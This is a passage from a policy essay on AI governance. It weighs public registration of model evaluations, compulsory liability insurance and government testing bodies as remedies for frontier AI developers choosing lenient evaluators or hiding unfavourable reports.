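A developer can hide an unfavourable report because outsiders don't know it exists. With a public register, the developer and the evaluator would record each evaluation before testing began, and the entry would stay there whatever the result, so outsiders would know about it. Leading medical journal editors adopted the same remedy in 2005, when they began to refuse clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.

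Suppose a developer commissions two evaluations of a model, passes one, fails the other and publishes only the pass. With the earlier figures (one model in ten is unsafe, safe models pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20%), a reader who sees only the pass would put the chance that the model is unsafe at 2.4%. A reader who checks the register finds a second evaluation with no published result. If developers publish every pass, the model must have failed it, and the chance rises to 16%, above the 10% before any testing.

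The register therefore puts pressure on developers to publish, even if the law doesn't require it. A developer with a good reason for withholding a report, such as a security secret, would want to explain itself. Registration addresses selective disclosure more directly than the other safeguards do because readers need only know how many times the developer tried, regardless of who paid the evaluators or whether they were lenient. Bolton and colleagues apply the same idea to credit ratings, proposing that agencies publish every rating an issuer pays for.

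The entry should also include the evaluator's original plan. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record, before testing, the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators would have to document and justify later changes, and the report would separate planned tests from exploratory ones added later. Without a recorded plan, an evaluator could run 20 tests and present the three that went well as the whole assignment. The plan would also show readers if a developer had cut a 20-day evaluation to four days.

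Readers also need to know how the evaluator got the job. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard summary that covers, among other things, who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, and how the developer chose and paid them. The paper scores 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025 on how fully they disclosed such details, from 0 to 2 in each of nine categories. Information about selection, pay and conflicts of interest averaged 0.15, the lowest of the nine.

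Only three reports, all by developers, gave any such information, and it mostly concerned people the developers had hired for comparison with the model. The seven reports from outside bodies, including METR, Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute, scored zero in this category. Disclosure has since improved, as SecureBio's account of its four days and the published terms of OpenAI's November agreements show, but it still depends largely on what each evaluator volunteers. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for disclosure about selection and conflicts, and only 2 for disclosure about access and resources.

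The register should also record when an evaluator's engagement ends. American public companies must tell the SEC when they change auditors and describe any recent disagreement, and the departing auditor states whether it agrees with the company's account. Registration rules could require the same of AI developers and their evaluators, so that the next evaluator would know what its predecessor had found. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for these disclosures.

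Developers will object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model. The register could seal such entries, with a date that nobody can alter, and open them when the model is released or after six months. Models that a company uses only internally would need the time limit, since they may never be released.

The hardest part of a registration rule is defining what counts as an evaluation. A developer could ask three firms for an informal "readiness review" and then register an evaluation with the friendliest, as bankers compared rating agencies' preliminary views before a deal. Requiring licensed evaluators to register evaluations as well would help, because they would risk their licences by running unregistered tests. Barring developers from citing unregistered evaluations in public would also help. Neither measure would stop a private rehearsal with an unlicensed consultant. Researchers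 who test public products uninvited should be exempt, because the developer has no control over what they publish.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that audit cards take time that small evaluators may not have, and that readers may be unable to verify them. An evaluator could describe a friendly selection process as competitive, but the false entry would leave a record that an inspector could check. California's AB 1405 will register people who audit AI systems, which makes them easier to find, but it doesn't require a public list of their audits.

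### Putting an insurer's money at risk

LawAI proposes that insurers, rather than verifiers hired by developers, assess developers. The law would require each frontier developer to hold liability insurance. Before selling a policy, the insurer would examine the company or hire an evaluator to do so, and would charge more for greater risk. If the examination was careless, the insurer would pay the resulting claims from its own capital. This would give it more reason to be careful than an evaluator, which risks its reputation by passing an unsafe model but may not lose it.

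In a separate blog post, the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers have commercial reasons to reduce risk as well as measure it. Lower risk lets them charge lower premiums, which attract customers, and once they have sold a policy, they keep whatever they save on claims. For these reasons, car insurers offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

Suppose the law requires each AI developer to carry $1 billion of insurance. A careless developer has a 1% chance each year of a claim that uses all of it, and a careful developer has a 0.1% chance. The insurer expects to pay out $10 million a year on the careless developer and $1 million on the careful one. Telling them apart is therefore worth up to $9 million a year to the insurer, many times the price of a basic evaluation, and the insurer gains nothing from a flattering report.

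Insurance only works this way if developers are liable for the harm. Ball's proposal to protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse would remove much of the liability an insurer would cover. The proposals are therefore hard to combine, because offering a liability shield in return for a certificate weakens the insurer's incentive to check.

The same $1 billion limit weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophes. If a model contributed to $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay only 1% of it, so it has no more reason to look for a flaw that could cause $100 billion of harm than for an equally likely one that could cause $1 billion. Raising the limit helps only up to the amount insurers can afford to pay. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover AI disasters itself and charge each developer a compulsory premium based on its risk. But officials would then have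 to assess that risk, and Trout acknowledges that governments could not pay for existential harm either.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests spreading the loss among investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up collateral and receive regular payments from the developer, and would lose the collateral if a defined disaster occurred. A regulator could make such a bond a condition of a licence. But the investors would need someone to estimate the risk, and if the developer hired the estimator, the issuer-pays problem would return.

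Developers could also shop for insurers. The lowest of several honest estimates tends to understate a developer's risk, just as the highest of several honest credit ratings tends to overstate an asset's value. A developer that takes the cheapest quote will therefore often get the insurer that has underestimated its risk the most. A car insurer that underprices its policies soon discovers the mistake from its claims. But an insurer that charged $2 million a year for the careless developer's $10 million risk would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim. Until then, its policies would look profitable and it would be taking customers from stricter rivals.

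CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* draws a warning from cyber insurance, which took about 20 years to mature and priced risk without making customers much safer. Insurers could not check whether customers had the protections they claimed. The article is mainly about businesses that use AI, and insurers often can't see which models those businesses run. Insurers of frontier developers would have only a handful of clients to inspect, and compulsory insurance would give them more power to demand records, though they would lose that power if one insurer agreed to look less closely.

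Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems. If no insurer would cover a developer, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban, and a government unwilling to enforce that ban would have to lower the requirement or provide the cover itself.

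The public would also learn little from knowing only that a developer had insurance. A published premium would be more useful because readers could compare what developers paid for each dollar of cover, and the figure would come from an insurer that stood to lose money by getting it wrong.

### Government evaluators

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies, which developers neither choose nor pay, carry out the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private evaluators under public oversight could more efficiently test finished products and audit security and company governance. They roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

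CAISI is far from that size. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, judges its $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded CAISI would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. A levy at Koivula and Tlaie's rate on six large developers would raise $60 million to $300 million a year, so industry fees could cover much of the cost.

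The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes a cheaper plan. Federally funded research centres, nonprofits whose government contracts restrict outside work, would test models' hacking abilities against classified standards. They would run an estimated 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first, and the estimated cost is $20 million to $50 million a year after the first year. Six developers with two evaluations each would need 12, so a fairly small team could cover the field for one kind of danger. Biological risk and companies' own safety decisions would need other specialists.

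A compulsory test can be meaningless if the agency running it has too little capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. A developer would then benefit from handing over records slowly. Pausing the deadline whenever CAISI is waiting for the developer would prevent this. The Institute adds that because there are only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry built from scratch.

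Britain offers some evidence that public evaluators can do the work. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with several recent models list multiple vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute and none found by CAISI. The comparison is imperfect because the developers wrote the documents and CAISI may have reported its findings in secret. Public agencies also draw on the same specialists as everyone else. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, reports that CAISI, the British institute and the EU's AI Office all need outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates. But when an agency hires METR or Apollo for a test, the client is at least the agency rather than the developer.

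Access remains voluntary in both countries. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the US government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not let the public see the tests and did not include every frontier company. A developer can also choose which government tests its model. Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for keeping Claude Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, but a developer that wanted an easier examiner could do the same. Developers would gain less from this if the two governments agreed to share their results with each other.

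Political independence is harder to provide. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to fall under the government's framework, and the agency helps write the classified standards for that decision. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, which reprints a Cato Institute commentary, describes how secrecy may lead outsiders to suspect that a company whose model passes has friends in the White House, or that one whose model fails has enemies there. Publishing the criteria, the evaluators' qualifications and as much of the reasoning as security allows would help. Assigning the tests to career staff who are protected from dismissal would probably help more.

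A government that can't test every model can still check private evaluators' work. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an independent "skilled person", appoint the reviewer itself and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues would adapt this for AI, with the fund's reserve paying for a second opinion on disputed findings. A lenient evaluator would then have to worry that someone the developer did not choose might repeat its work. But officials who could order a review at any time could use it to harass a company they disliked, and a review that had to wait for an incident would come too late. Kalkar and colleagues leave open what should trigger a review.
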